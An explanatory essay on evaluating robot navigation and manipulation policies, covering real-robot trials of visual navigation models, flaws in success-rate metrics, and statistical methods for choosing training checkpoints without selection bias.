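Some research groups release navigation policies trained on many hours of recordings, so that others can run them on a new robot in a new place without further training. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five of these policies, which they call visual navigation models, on two robots in five places. These models steer by camera images alone, unlike the lidar-guided BARN robots.

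### Following a chain of stored images

The models learn by imitation from recordings of robots that people drove. *ViNT* (Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of the five learns. The training program picks one view from a recording and a second from a little later. From these, the model learns to predict the path the robot took and the number of time steps between the two views, which serves as an estimate of distance.

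A goal image is of little use until the robot is near the place it shows. For a longer route, a person first drives the robot from start to goal while the camera saves images at regular intervals. Guerrier, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, a follow-up study, set out how the robot then repeats the route:

1. The model compares the current view with a few neighbouring images in the chain and predicts the distance to each.
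2. The program takes the image with the smallest predicted distance as the robot's place in the chain.
3. If that distance is below a threshold, the program moves on to the next image.
4. The robot drives along the path that the model predicts towards the selected image.
5. When its place in the chain is the last image, the program declares the goal reached and stops.

No step measures the robot's position. The program can report that the robot has reached the goal without matching the last image, because step 3 moves on to that image as soon as the second-to-last one seems close enough.

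The method also depends on the robot staying near the recorded path. *CostNav* (2025) notes that when a robot swerves around a pedestrian, its view stops resembling the stored images and the model cannot find its place again.

### Collisions in the corridor and the office

A tracked robot called Bunker drove along a 3.7 m corridor, around a 28 m loop through an office and 19 m across a snowy car park. Spot, a four-legged robot, climbed a staircase and followed a 20 m indoor route, the Arena, which ended at the third of three open doors. Each model made between three and ten runs in a place, and CrossFormer ran only in the corridor and the Arena. Spot's own controller prevents collisions, so the collision counts come from Bunker, which has no such protection:

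| Model | Corridor: collisions | Corridor: declared goals | Office: collisions | Office: declared goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | not tested |

In the office, the gap between ViNT and NaviBridger is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001 by Fisher's test). GNM, with five collisions, is not clearly different from either (*p* = 0.14 for both).

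Collisions and declared goals add up to the number of runs in every row, so each run apparently ended in one or the other. A robot that crashed therefore had no chance to recognise its goal. Guerrier and colleagues write that NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer failed in the corridor at both collision avoidance and goal recognition, but the corridor results are evidence only of failure to avoid collisions.

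### How a success rate can hide collisions

Researchers have usually judged these models by success rate, based on how far the robot got or how close to the goal it finished. In the corridor, the average final distance from the goal ranged from 0.33 m for GNM to 1.73 m for CrossFormer, with little variation between runs. If success meant finishing within 2 m of the goal, all 15 runs would count as successes, including the eight that ended in a collision. The route is so short that a robot comes within 2 m of the goal after driving less than half of it.

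*NoMaD* (Sridhar, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which describes the model's original tests, also gives no collision figures for navigating to a known goal, only a 90% success rate. It reports both success and collisions for exploring unfamiliar places.

*CARE* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested ViNT ten times on each of three robots in a 24 m corridor with unfamiliar boxes. It reported both collisions and arrival rate, and runs with collisions could still count as arrivals. ViNT reached the goal in half its runs on both a LoCoBot and a RoboMaster, but averaged 0.4 collisions per run on the LoCoBot and 1.0 on the RoboMaster.

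The causes of a model's failures also suggest how to improve it. *NavWAM* (2026) reports 24 real-robot runs for each of three models and counts a run as successful if it ends within 1 m of the goal. Two of the models, NWM and OmniVLA, each failed seven runs because of collisions, but NWM also wandered off in 13 runs and OmniVLA in only three. Better obstacle avoidance could address most of OmniVLA's failures but only about a third of NWM's.

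### A declared goal is not a reached goal

A robot can also avoid every obstacle and stop in the wrong place. In the Arena and the snow, Guerrier and colleagues recorded both how often the program declared the goal and how far from it the robot finished:

| Model | Arena: declared goals | Arena: average distance left | Snow: declared goals | Snow: average distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 2 of 3 | 0.9 m | 3 of 3 | 1.1 m |
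| ViNT | 2 of 5 | 3.1 m | 3 of 3 | 10.0 m |
| NoMaD | 5 of 5 | 8.0 m | 3 of 3 | 10.8 m |
| NaviBridger | 3 of 5 | 11.2 m | 3 of 3 | 4.8 m |
| CrossFormer | 5 of 5 | 10.6 m | not tested | not tested |

Every model declared the goal reached in every snow trial, but ViNT and NoMaD stopped with more than half the route remaining on average. In the Arena, the two models that declared the most goals finished 8 m or more from the target, probably because the other doorways looked much like the right one.

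The office averages mix runs that crashed with runs that ended in a declared goal, but the spread of the distances helps to separate them. NoMaD finished 7.2 m from the goal on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8 m. If a share *q* of the runs crashed, the average distances of the two groups can differ by at most

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For NoMaD, *q* is 0.2 and the limit is 14.5 m, so the eight runs in which it declared the goal reached must have ended at least 4.3 m from the goal on average (7.2 − 0.2 × 14.5). GNM's average of 9.5 m and standard deviation of 9.4 m are consistent with five runs that stopped close to the goal and five that crashed about 19 m short of it. So GNM probably recognised the goal more accurately than NoMaD when it got there, even though it crashed more often.

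### Blur and sun flare on the stored images

Guerrier and colleagues repeated the corridor test with motion blur or sun flare added to the stored images. They left the live camera view unchanged, which avoided processing each frame during the run. The flare test therefore resembles driving on a day without glare using a map recorded in glare. It does not test how a model drives into glare, because its view of the walls and obstacles stays clear. RobustNav and NavTrust instead altered the images the policy received as it drove.

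Only GNM and ViNT took the test, because the other three models had failed in the clean corridor:

| Model | Measure | Clean | Blur | Sun flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | Declared goals | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GNM | Average distance left | 0.33 m | 0.62 m | 0.40 m |
| ViNT | Declared goals | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ViNT | Average distance left | 0.40 m | 0.30 m | 0.21 m |

GNM's drop from three declared goals to one under blur could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.4). Even a drop from three to none would give *p* = 0.1, so no result from three runs per condition could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. With four runs each, only a drop from four to none would reach it (*p* = 0.03). Pooling both models and both faults gives eight declared goals in 12 runs, compared with six in six clean runs, which is not a significant difference either (*p* = 0.25).

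The test cannot establish either robustness or harm. Guerrier and colleagues describe navigation by GNM and ViNT under these faults as reliable, but ViNT's three declared goals under flare are consistent with any true rate from 29% to 100%. More encouragingly, both models still finished close to the goal on average. Under blur, GNM seems to have come near the goal without recognising it, the opposite of the error that ViNT and NoMaD made in the snow. The study gives no collision counts for this test, so some of those runs may have ended in a crash near the goal.

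Testing only the models that passed the clean corridor saves robot time, but some models may pass by luck. A model that recognises the goal in 70% of clean runs has a 34% chance of doing so in all three. In the next three runs it would average 2.1 successes, even with no fault added. Running fresh clean trials alongside the altered ones would have removed this bias. The rule also excluded NoMaD, which would have been worth testing because *Sem-NaVAE* (2026) reports that minor changes in lighting hurt NoMaD's performance.

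A stored map can also become outdated when the place changes. In the *VISTA* experiments, Guerrier and colleagues recorded a route through an open door, then closed the door before the robot reached it. The robot halted in all five runs and continued when the door reopened. The new model could therefore respond when the live view didn't match its map, though a closed door is a much larger change than a patch of glare.

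### What the trials show about architecture

Of the five models, GNM uses the simplest network. ViNT and CrossFormer use transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to relate to one another. NoMaD and NaviBridger use diffusion, which starts with a random path and removes noise from it in steps. Guerrier and colleagues conclude that complex designs do not guarantee good navigation, that researchers may undervalue simple designs, and that diffusion models are fragile in changed conditions.

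One counterexample is enough to support the first conclusion, and NaviBridger's nine collisions in ten office runs provide it. The case for simple designs is weaker. GNM finished closest to the goal in the snow, but each model had only three runs. With so few runs, a test that ranks the distances cannot give a *p*-value below 0.1 for two models, even if every run of one finished closer to the goal than every run of the other. In the office, GNM collided more often than the more complex ViNT.

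The evidence against diffusion is even weaker. Neither diffusion model was tested with blur and flare, and NaviBridger finished closer to the goal than ViNT in the snow. There is also only one trained model of each design, so differences in training could explain some of the results.

Guerrier and colleagues suggest that the image encoder, the part of the network that turns pictures into features, matters more than overall complexity. They attribute the similar goal recognition of four models to a shared encoder, but they also describe NaviBridger as using a different one. They name the small number of trials as a key limitation and caution that weather and lighting may have influenced the snow results.

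The same model can perform very differently on another robot. NoMaD hit something in all three of its runs along Bunker's short corridor. Kim and colleagues ran NoMaD and ViNT ten times each along their 24 m corridor, without added boxes, on a LoCoBot much like the robot used to develop the released models. Neither model collided. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in NoMaD's results (*p* = 0.003), but the robot, the camera and the corridor all differed. The ranking of models can also change. *STRNet* (2026) reports a slightly lower collision figure for NaviBridger than for ViNT under noisy conditions (0.47 against 0.52), the reverse of their order in the office.

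A navigation model can fail when the robot slows down. In the *VISTA* experiments, ViNT completed a sharp hallway turn in all three runs at 0.4 m/s, but in none of the three runs at 0.2 m/s or the three at 0.1 m/s. This is probably because ViNT predicts its path in steps, and the program multiplies each step by the distance the robot can cover between decisions to suit robots of different speeds.

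At four decisions a second, the robot moves 10 cm per step at 0.4 m/s but 2.5 cm at 0.1 m/s. Unless the model changes its prediction, a bend with a radius of 1 m shrinks to 25 cm and the robot turns too sharply. The driving models that Tampuu and colleagues trained on fast driving also turned too early when the cars drove slowly. The *VISTA* model receives the robot's recent movements in the same units as its predicted path, and it completed the turn in all three runs at 0.1 m/s.

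### Instruction-following robots in ten scenes

More trials support firmer conclusions about whole systems, though not always about their parts. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* compares two systems that follow written directions on a wheeled robot. Its ten scenes include laboratories, libraries, cafés, homes and a garden. Both systems attempted the same ten tasks in each scene once, with the same starting points and directions, for a total of 200 runs.

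One system, JanusVLN, uses a single network to turn images from a forward-facing camera into movement commands. The other, CLASH, is hierarchical. It chooses a point to drive to, and separate software plans the way there. The results were:

| Measure | JanusVLN | CLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 61% | 66% |
| Success on the real robot (stopped within 3 m of the goal) | 22% | 51% |
| Came within 3 m of the goal at some point | 27% | 67% |
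| Stopped within 3 m and in the place described | 17% | 37% |
| Collided | 51% | 7% |

With 100 runs each, the gap in real-world success is far too large to be due to chance. But CLASH also had a panoramic camera and a lidar, so the gap cannot be attributed to its hierarchical design alone, as the study notes. Collisions account for much of the gap. Among runs without a collision, JanusVLN succeeded in 22 of 49 (45%) and CLASH in 51 of 93 (55%), and chance could easily produce that difference. However, JanusVLN's collision-free runs were probably the easier ones, so this comparison may favor JanusVLN.

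The drop from simulation also combines the effects of moving to real robots and giving harder directions. Of the 100 tasks, 70 had step-by-step directions like those in the simulated benchmark. Another 20 only hinted at the goal, for example by mentioning that the speaker was tired and wanted to go to the bed, and ten required the robot to turn back. CLASH succeeded in seven of the 20 and none of the ten, which leaves 44 successes in the 70 step-by-step tasks (63%). This is close to its 66% in simulation, so harder directions explain most of its drop. JanusVLN succeeded in only 15 of the same 70 tasks (21%), still far below its 61% in simulation.

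Stopping in the right place was difficult here too. CLASH came within 3 m of the goal in 67 runs but stopped there in only 51. In 14 of those 51, it stopped in the wrong place according to the directions, such as just inside a door it should have gone through.

CLASH's collision rate averaged 7% over ten scenes, but all seven collisions took place in two of them, where steps lay below the area that the lidar scanned. The rate was 35% in those two scenes and zero in the other eight, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular building.

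The scenes also differed in lighting, but the researchers did not repeat any scene under different light. Their real images contained more lens flare and motion blur than the simulated ones, which may have contributed to JanusVLN's failures. Layout, furniture and tasks varied between scenes as well, and each system made only ten runs per scene. A score of five out of ten has a Wilson interval of 24–76%, so even a large effect of lighting would be hard to detect by comparing scenes. Repeating the same tasks in one room with the blinds open and closed would test the effect of lighting directly.

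## Choosing a checkpoint without testing each one on the robot

Testing ten checkpoints 20 times each takes 200 real runs. Kadian and colleagues needed six minutes per run with their LoCoBot, and at that rate 200 runs take 20 hours of robot time for a single condition. Developers therefore usually narrow the choice with a faster method and test only a few checkpoints on the robot, if any.

### Four ways to choose

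| Method | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last checkpoint | None | The policy may have got worse before training ended |
| Take the lowest validation loss | Some recordings and a little computing | A policy can match recordings closely and still fail when it controls the robot |
| Take the best score in a simulated sweep | A simulator and many simulated runs | The simulator may lack the change that matters |
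| Run real trials on a shortlist | Robot time and an operator | Each checkpoint gets few trials, and the best one may not be on the list |

**The last checkpoint** is sometimes the best. In *WireCraft*, Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to plug in a cable. With one type of policy, the arm inserted the connector in 3% of runs after 25,000 training steps, 9% after 40,000 and 30% after 100,000, when training ended.

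However, a late checkpoint can have a good average success rate and still have lost the ability to succeed from some starting positions. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, ran simulated arm policies many times from each of a set of starting positions. They measured the share of positions from which at least one run succeeded. This share peaked earlier in training than the average success rate, then fell. Suppose a policy at first succeeds half the time from each of two positions, and later always succeeds from the first and never from the second. Its average success rate is 50% at both points.

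**Validation loss** is the policy's error on recordings the developer kept out of training, calculated the same way as during training. It is the standard criterion for choosing a checkpoint in much of machine learning and suits policies that learn by imitation.

A simulated sweep such as DeepRacer's robust evaluation lets the policy act and make mistakes, but its value depends on whether policies rank in the same order in simulation as on the real robot.

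**Real trials on a shortlist** measure what the developer wants to know. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run fewer of them. Ranking five checkpoints means deciding which is better in each of ten pairs, and AnyRank divides the permitted risk of any wrong decision, say 5%, among the pairs. Once there is enough evidence to decide one pair, its share of the risk passes to the others, which then need less evidence. The method also gives more runs to the checkpoints that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer real runs than earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee. Simulated results can set the initial division of risk. If they are misleading, the method needs more runs, but the chance of a wrong ranking stays within the chosen limit.

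### Held-out error and 930 real runs

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy to make a low-cost arm pick a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. The policies were trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints on 25 further recorded demonstrations and compared the scores with success in 930 runs on the real arm. The main score was the average difference between the policy's joint commands and the demonstrator's.

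A useful error measure should have a strong negative correlation with success. One type, Diffusion Policy, appears twice because Cowling also trained it on recordings without the pause before the demonstrator first moved:

| Policy | Held-out error against success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
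| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Policies trained on more demonstrations had lower errors and succeeded more often, which accounts for nearly all of the correlations in the first column. A developer already knows how many demonstrations each policy was trained on. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, no correlation was distinguishable from zero.

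Across the five rows, ranking the policies by error almost reversed their order by success. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so the policies with lower errors succeeded less often. An ordering this close to a complete reversal would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Part of the reversal arises because Cowling scored some policies over 24 steps and others over as many as 100, and errors grow with time. But the policy with the lowest error, Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings, succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

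In 96% of that policy's runs, the arm never left its resting position. The full recordings begin with a pause, during which the correct command is to stay still, so a policy that never moves gives the correct command for all of those images. No recording shows an arm still at rest when it should have started moving. Removing the pause from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, but the error showed no improvement. When Cowling counted only the runs in which the SmolVLA arm moved, the error predicted success well (−0.81).

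Lighting also affected the results. The demonstrations took place at about 500 lux and the real runs at 117 to 394 lux. In a separate test in brighter light, Diffusion Policy moved the arm in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in the dimmer room (*p* = 0.0004). Recordings made in the same light as the training data could not have revealed this effect.

The choice of error measure also affects which checkpoint a developer would pick. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by repairing deliberately corrupted commands, and their loss measures the error in those repairs. In every training setup, this loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose two- to five-fold. Meanwhile, the error in the commands the policies produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

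Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so the study does not directly test choosing between checkpoints from one training run. Most checkpoints also had only ten real runs, too few to show small differences between them. The evidence against using held-out error to choose between types of policy is stronger.

### How RACE scores a checkpoint

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, also score checkpoints on recordings of successful runs, but they try to separate harmless errors from serious ones. The method has four steps:

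1. For each moment in a recording, a program finds other moments when the robot's camera view and joint positions were similar.
2. It measures how much the recorded actions differ among those moments and uses this to set a threshold, η. The threshold is tight where successful runs all did nearly the same thing, such as lining up a part, and loose where they varied.
3. It compares the checkpoint's action with the recorded one. If the difference δ is within the threshold, the moment scores 1. Otherwise the score shrinks as the difference grows.
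4. It multiplies the scores together as the recording goes on, then averages this running product over time.

For an action with a single part, the score at moment *t* and the score for a recording of *T* moments are

$$w_t = \exp\left(-\max\left(0,\ \frac{\delta_t}{\eta_t}-1\right)\right), \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_1 w_2 \cdots w_t$$

When an action has several parts, such as movement and rotation, the program scores each part and gives the lowest scores more weight.

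Suppose a recording has ten moments. Policy A copies it exactly except at the third moment, when its error is three times the threshold. Policy B has an error of 0.8 thresholds throughout. The average error is 0.3 thresholds for A and 0.8 for B, so A is better on held-out error. B's RACE score is 1. A's third moment scores *e*⁻² = 0.135, which reduces every later product too, so A's RACE score is (1 + 1 + 8 × 0.135)/10 = 0.31. Later moments are marked down because, after a large mistake, the robot would no longer be where the recording shows it. If A made the same mistake at the ninth moment, it would score 0.83, even though the mistake might be just as likely to ruin the run.

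In one simulated test, Kim and colleagues disturbed a policy in two ways that each changed its average error by about 2.5%. Small disturbances throughout lowered success by 4 points and the RACE score by 1%. Larger disturbances when the robot was aligning a lid with its box lowered success by 40 points and the RACE score by 53%.

For the main simulated test, Kim and colleagues trained policies on eight two-armed tasks, ten times each, and saved 12 checkpoints per training run. They measured each checkpoint's true performance with 200 simulated runs. Using ten held-out demonstrations, the methods did as follows:

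| Method | Correlation with success | Best checkpoint ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 75% | 95% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 59% | 75% |
| Random choice | 0 | 8% | 25% | 42% |

RACE's advantage over validation loss comes almost entirely from two tasks, sorting cans and making coffee. On these, validation loss had correlations of −0.89 and −0.40 with success, while RACE had 0.82 and 0.59. On the other six tasks, the correlation averaged 0.91 for validation loss and 0.87 for RACE. RACE therefore seems most valuable as protection against cases where validation loss fails badly, which a developer cannot recognise in advance.

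The physical test took 1,800 runs on a robot arm, covering two types of policy, three tasks per policy, ten checkpoints per task and 30 runs per checkpoint. For the diffusion policy, validation loss ranked the checkpoints roughly backwards, while RACE's rankings agreed with success on all three tasks. For the large pretrained policy, validation loss did moderately well and RACE did better. On the task of putting an apple in a bowl, RACE's correlation with success was 0.83, though with only ten checkpoints the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.96.

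RACE also has settings, such as the number of similar moments to compare. Kim and colleagues adjusted them for each task, and using the same settings for all simulated tasks lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. If a developer needs known success rates to adjust the settings for a new task, RACE saves less robot time. The score ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, so Kim and colleagues recommend real tests for the checkpoints it selects.

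### Scarce trials at the REAL-I contest

*How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams chose checkpoints in the REAL-I contest at ICRA 2026. The teams trained policies for a two-armed humanoid from a fixed set of recordings. Each team could test on the real robot only a few times a day, and every test took time to set up and reset, so nobody could compare many checkpoints that way.

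The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, scored 71.0 points out of 100. It had left unusually short and long recordings out of its training data and chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on those recordings. The second team, RCL-Lab, had no robot of its own to test on. It took the last checkpoint from each training run and scored 69.1.

The teams also used different pretrained models and prepared their data differently, so the 1.9-point gap does not measure the value of NUS-CLEAR's method. But RCL-Lab did well with its last checkpoint. NUS-CLEAR's unusual recordings were probably a better check than ordinary ones, because they contained hesitations and recoveries that the training data mostly lacked.

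The final took place at a new location, with different lighting and table layouts. NUS-CLEAR found that its checkpoint from the previous stage did much worse there than checkpoints trained further on about 100 recordings from the new setup. Having local data may have mattered more than the choice among the later checkpoints.

### From robot arms to navigation

Cowling, Kim and colleagues, and the REAL-I teams all studied manipulation, in which a robot handles objects. Their correlations may not apply to a robot that drives. Navigation policies usually make more decisions per run, and a robot in open space can recover from errors that would ruin a grasp.

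The main weakness of held-out error probably carries over, because recordings of good driving rarely show a robot stopped with its front against a wall. Cowling notes that driving policies have a similar problem with starting from a stop. If stopped cars in the training data usually stay stopped, a policy can learn to stay stopped too.

*AirPlayground* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trained seven types of navigation policy to fly simulated drones through 3D reconstructions of real places. The policy that matched the expert's path most closely in familiar scenes, with an average error of 0.5 cm, reached its goal in 21% of flights. Another, with an average error of 8.7 cm, succeeded in 50%. Across all seven policies, the correlation between error and success was +0.29, whereas it would be negative if lower error predicted more success. Seven policies are too few to show that the true correlation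 is positive, but these results don't support choosing the policy with the lowest error.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at 180 passages close to obstacles. The average error was between 8 and 9 cm whether the predicted path ran closer to the obstacle than the expert's or further away. But the drone hit the obstacle 37% of the time when the predicted path ran closer, compared with 13% when it ran further away. It would therefore be useful to measure a navigation policy's distance to obstacles as well as its average error. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) also found a weak relationship in simulated driving, weaker than earlier studies had reported.

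RACE might suit navigation, since its thresholds would tighten in a doorway and relax in an open hall. But if the robot passes an obstacle on the left in every recording, a checkpoint that passes it safely on the right will get a low score. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, like DeepRacer's, has no demonstrations to compare with, but a developer could record successful laps instead. Kim and colleagues tried a version of this in simulation, using successful runs by a separately trained policy, and the average correlation was 0.79.

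### Why the winner's score is too high

Selection bias can be large even when the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 70% and get ten test runs. The average score will be about 7 out of 10, but the developer will look at the highest score, which will usually overstate that checkpoint's success rate.

Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one checkpoint scores *k* or lower. The best of *m* checkpoints scores *k* or lower only if all of them do, which has probability *F*(*k*)ᵐ. With *n* runs each, the expected best score is

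$$E[\text{best}] = n - \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} F(k)^m$$

For ten checkpoints and ten runs, only the last few terms matter:

| *k* | Probability that one checkpoint scores *k* or lower | Probability that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.198 |
| 9 | 0.972 | 0.751 |

The expected best score is therefore 10 − 0.751 − 0.198 − 0.008, or about 9.0. The developer will typically report a 90% success rate for a checkpoint that succeeds 70% of the time.

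An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this. There is a 25% chance that at least one of the ten checkpoints gets a perfect score, and the Wilson interval for ten out of ten starts at 72%, so a nominal 95% interval for the winner would miss the true rate a quarter of the time. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) narrowed a long series of robot-arm checkpoints to six finalists and tested each in 400 scenarios, but notes that its intervals do not correct for the selection. The chosen checkpoint beat a later one by three successes in 400, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

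The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of runs per checkpoint. With 30 checkpoints instead of ten, the expected best score is 9.6 out of 10. With ten checkpoints and 100 runs each, it is about 77 out of 100. *Show Your Work* (2019) uses a similar calculation for language models to estimate the best validation score researchers could expect after trying a given number of settings.

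Fresh trials of the winner remove the bias only if the developer reports them alone. In the example, ten fresh runs would average seven successes, but adding them to the original ten would give about 16 out of 20, which still overstates the true rate by 10 percentage points. If the developer switches to the runner-up because the fresh result is disappointing, the fresh trials have become part of the selection, so the runner-up needs fresh trials of its own.

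*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) shows the size of the effect for the software that surrounds a language model, rather than for a robot policy. A program repeatedly tried two modified versions of that software and kept a promising one. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were chosen, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 in fresh tests. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe their simulated results for cable insertion as optimistic, because they reported scores from the same runs they used to choose the best checkpoints.

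Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can still be sensible. Suppose the checkpoints' true success rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A checkpoint that succeeds in nine of ten trials then has an expected true rate of about 77%. That is 13 points below its score but still about 7 points better than a random choice.

### Separate conditions for training, selection and final testing

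Fresh trials correct for luck in the test runs, but not for a checkpoint that happens to suit the condition used to choose it. Suppose ten checkpoints each average a 60% success rate over many unfamiliar conditions, with a standard deviation of 10 points between conditions. If a developer tests them all in sunlight, with enough runs to remove luck, the best one will succeed about 75% of the time. Fresh trials in sunlight will again give about 75%. In a dim room, the same checkpoint will average 60% if performance there is unrelated to performance in sunlight.

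A condition used to select a checkpoint does not count as held out. Image recognition researchers have the same problem when they test models on unfamiliar kinds of picture. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls selection on the test setting "oracle" selection, to distinguish it from methods that use only the training settings. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the reported gains on one such test disappeared when researchers stopped using the test setting to choose their models.

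The solution is to divide the conditions into three groups. The policy trains in the first, the developer chooses a checkpoint in the second, and the third measures the chosen checkpoint. For a small race car, the division could look like this:

| | Training | Selection | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Ceiling lights at 300–600 lux | One lamp from the side | Sunlight through a window |
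| Speed | 0.8–1.2 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Barriers | Full-height screens | Low screens | No screens |
| Surface | Carpet | Vinyl | Polished concrete |

The selection conditions differ from training because a test in familiar conditions may favour a checkpoint that has overfitted to them. *OoD-Bench* (2021) uses a selection set that matches neither the training nor the test data, on the assumption that a model that copes with one unfamiliar setting will cope with another. That assumption can fail. A checkpoint that handles a side lamp well may have learned to ignore shadows, which should help in sunlight, but its success with the lamp is weak evidence of how it will perform on concrete. Covering all four kinds of change in the selection group reduces the risk.

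The developer should first change one row at a time, keeping the other three at their training settings, and then change all four at once, as on DeepRacer's tape track. The combination has to be physically possible to drive. If the concrete is too slippery for the tightest bend at 1.6 m/s, every checkpoint will fail.

Simulated runs can cover much of the selection column, with real trials for a shortlist of checkpoints. The final column requires the real robot, but only for one checkpoint. Twenty runs in each of the four unseen conditions and 20 in the training condition make 100 runs, which take ten hours at six minutes each.

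If the developer picks another checkpoint after seeing the final results, the final conditions have been used for selection, and an unbiased test needs new ones. Testing under several final conditions reduces this problem, because one checkpoint is unlikely to do well in all of them by luck. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends multiple test settings for this reason. Zhang and colleagues use each place for only one purpose, with 70 for training, eight for choosing checkpoints and 16 for the final test.

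### Average, worst condition or lower bound

After a sweep of the selection conditions, the developer still has to turn several scores into one choice. In this invented example, checkpoint A has had five runs in each condition, and B and C have had 20:

| Checkpoint | Side lamp | 1.4 m/s | Low screens | Vinyl | Average | Worst condition | Lower 95% bound on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
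| A | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 | **90%** | 60% | 70% |
| B | 15/20 | 16/20 | 16/20 | 15/20 | 78% | **75%** | 67% |
| C | 19/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 | 13/20 | 88% | 65% | **78%** |

Checkpoint A has the highest average, B ranks first when each checkpoint is judged by its worst condition, and C has the highest lower bound. The lower bound, shown in the last column, is the lower end of the Wilson interval for each checkpoint's total.

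The average suits a robot that will meet the four conditions about equally often. If it will spend most of its time on vinyl, the developer should give that condition more weight, which favours B. The average also ignores the number of runs. A leads C by only 2.5 points, and A's score comes from a quarter as many runs.

**Scoring by the worst condition** suits a robot that must work wherever a customer puts it, because good results in easy conditions can't hide a failure. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, especially with few runs. If a checkpoint's true success rate is 80% in all four conditions, its expected worst score is 61% with five runs per condition and 71% with 20. The rule therefore penalises A for having few runs, and a fair comparison needs equal numbers of runs.

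**The lower bound** favors checkpoints that have performed well over many runs, so it is useful when some checkpoints have more runs than others. If they all had the same number, it would rank them exactly as the average does. The winner's bound is somewhat optimistic, as is any score used for selection. The bound can also hide poor performance in one condition, as it does here, where C wins although it fails about a third of its runs on vinyl.

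A developer who cares about both problems can calculate a lower bound for each condition and choose the checkpoint whose lowest bound is highest. On vinyl, the bounds are 23% for A, 53% for B and 43% for C, so this rule picks B. In simulation, giving A another 15 runs in each condition before deciding would be better still. The developer should also choose the rule before the sweep, because someone who sees the table first can find a reason to prefer any of the three checkpoints.
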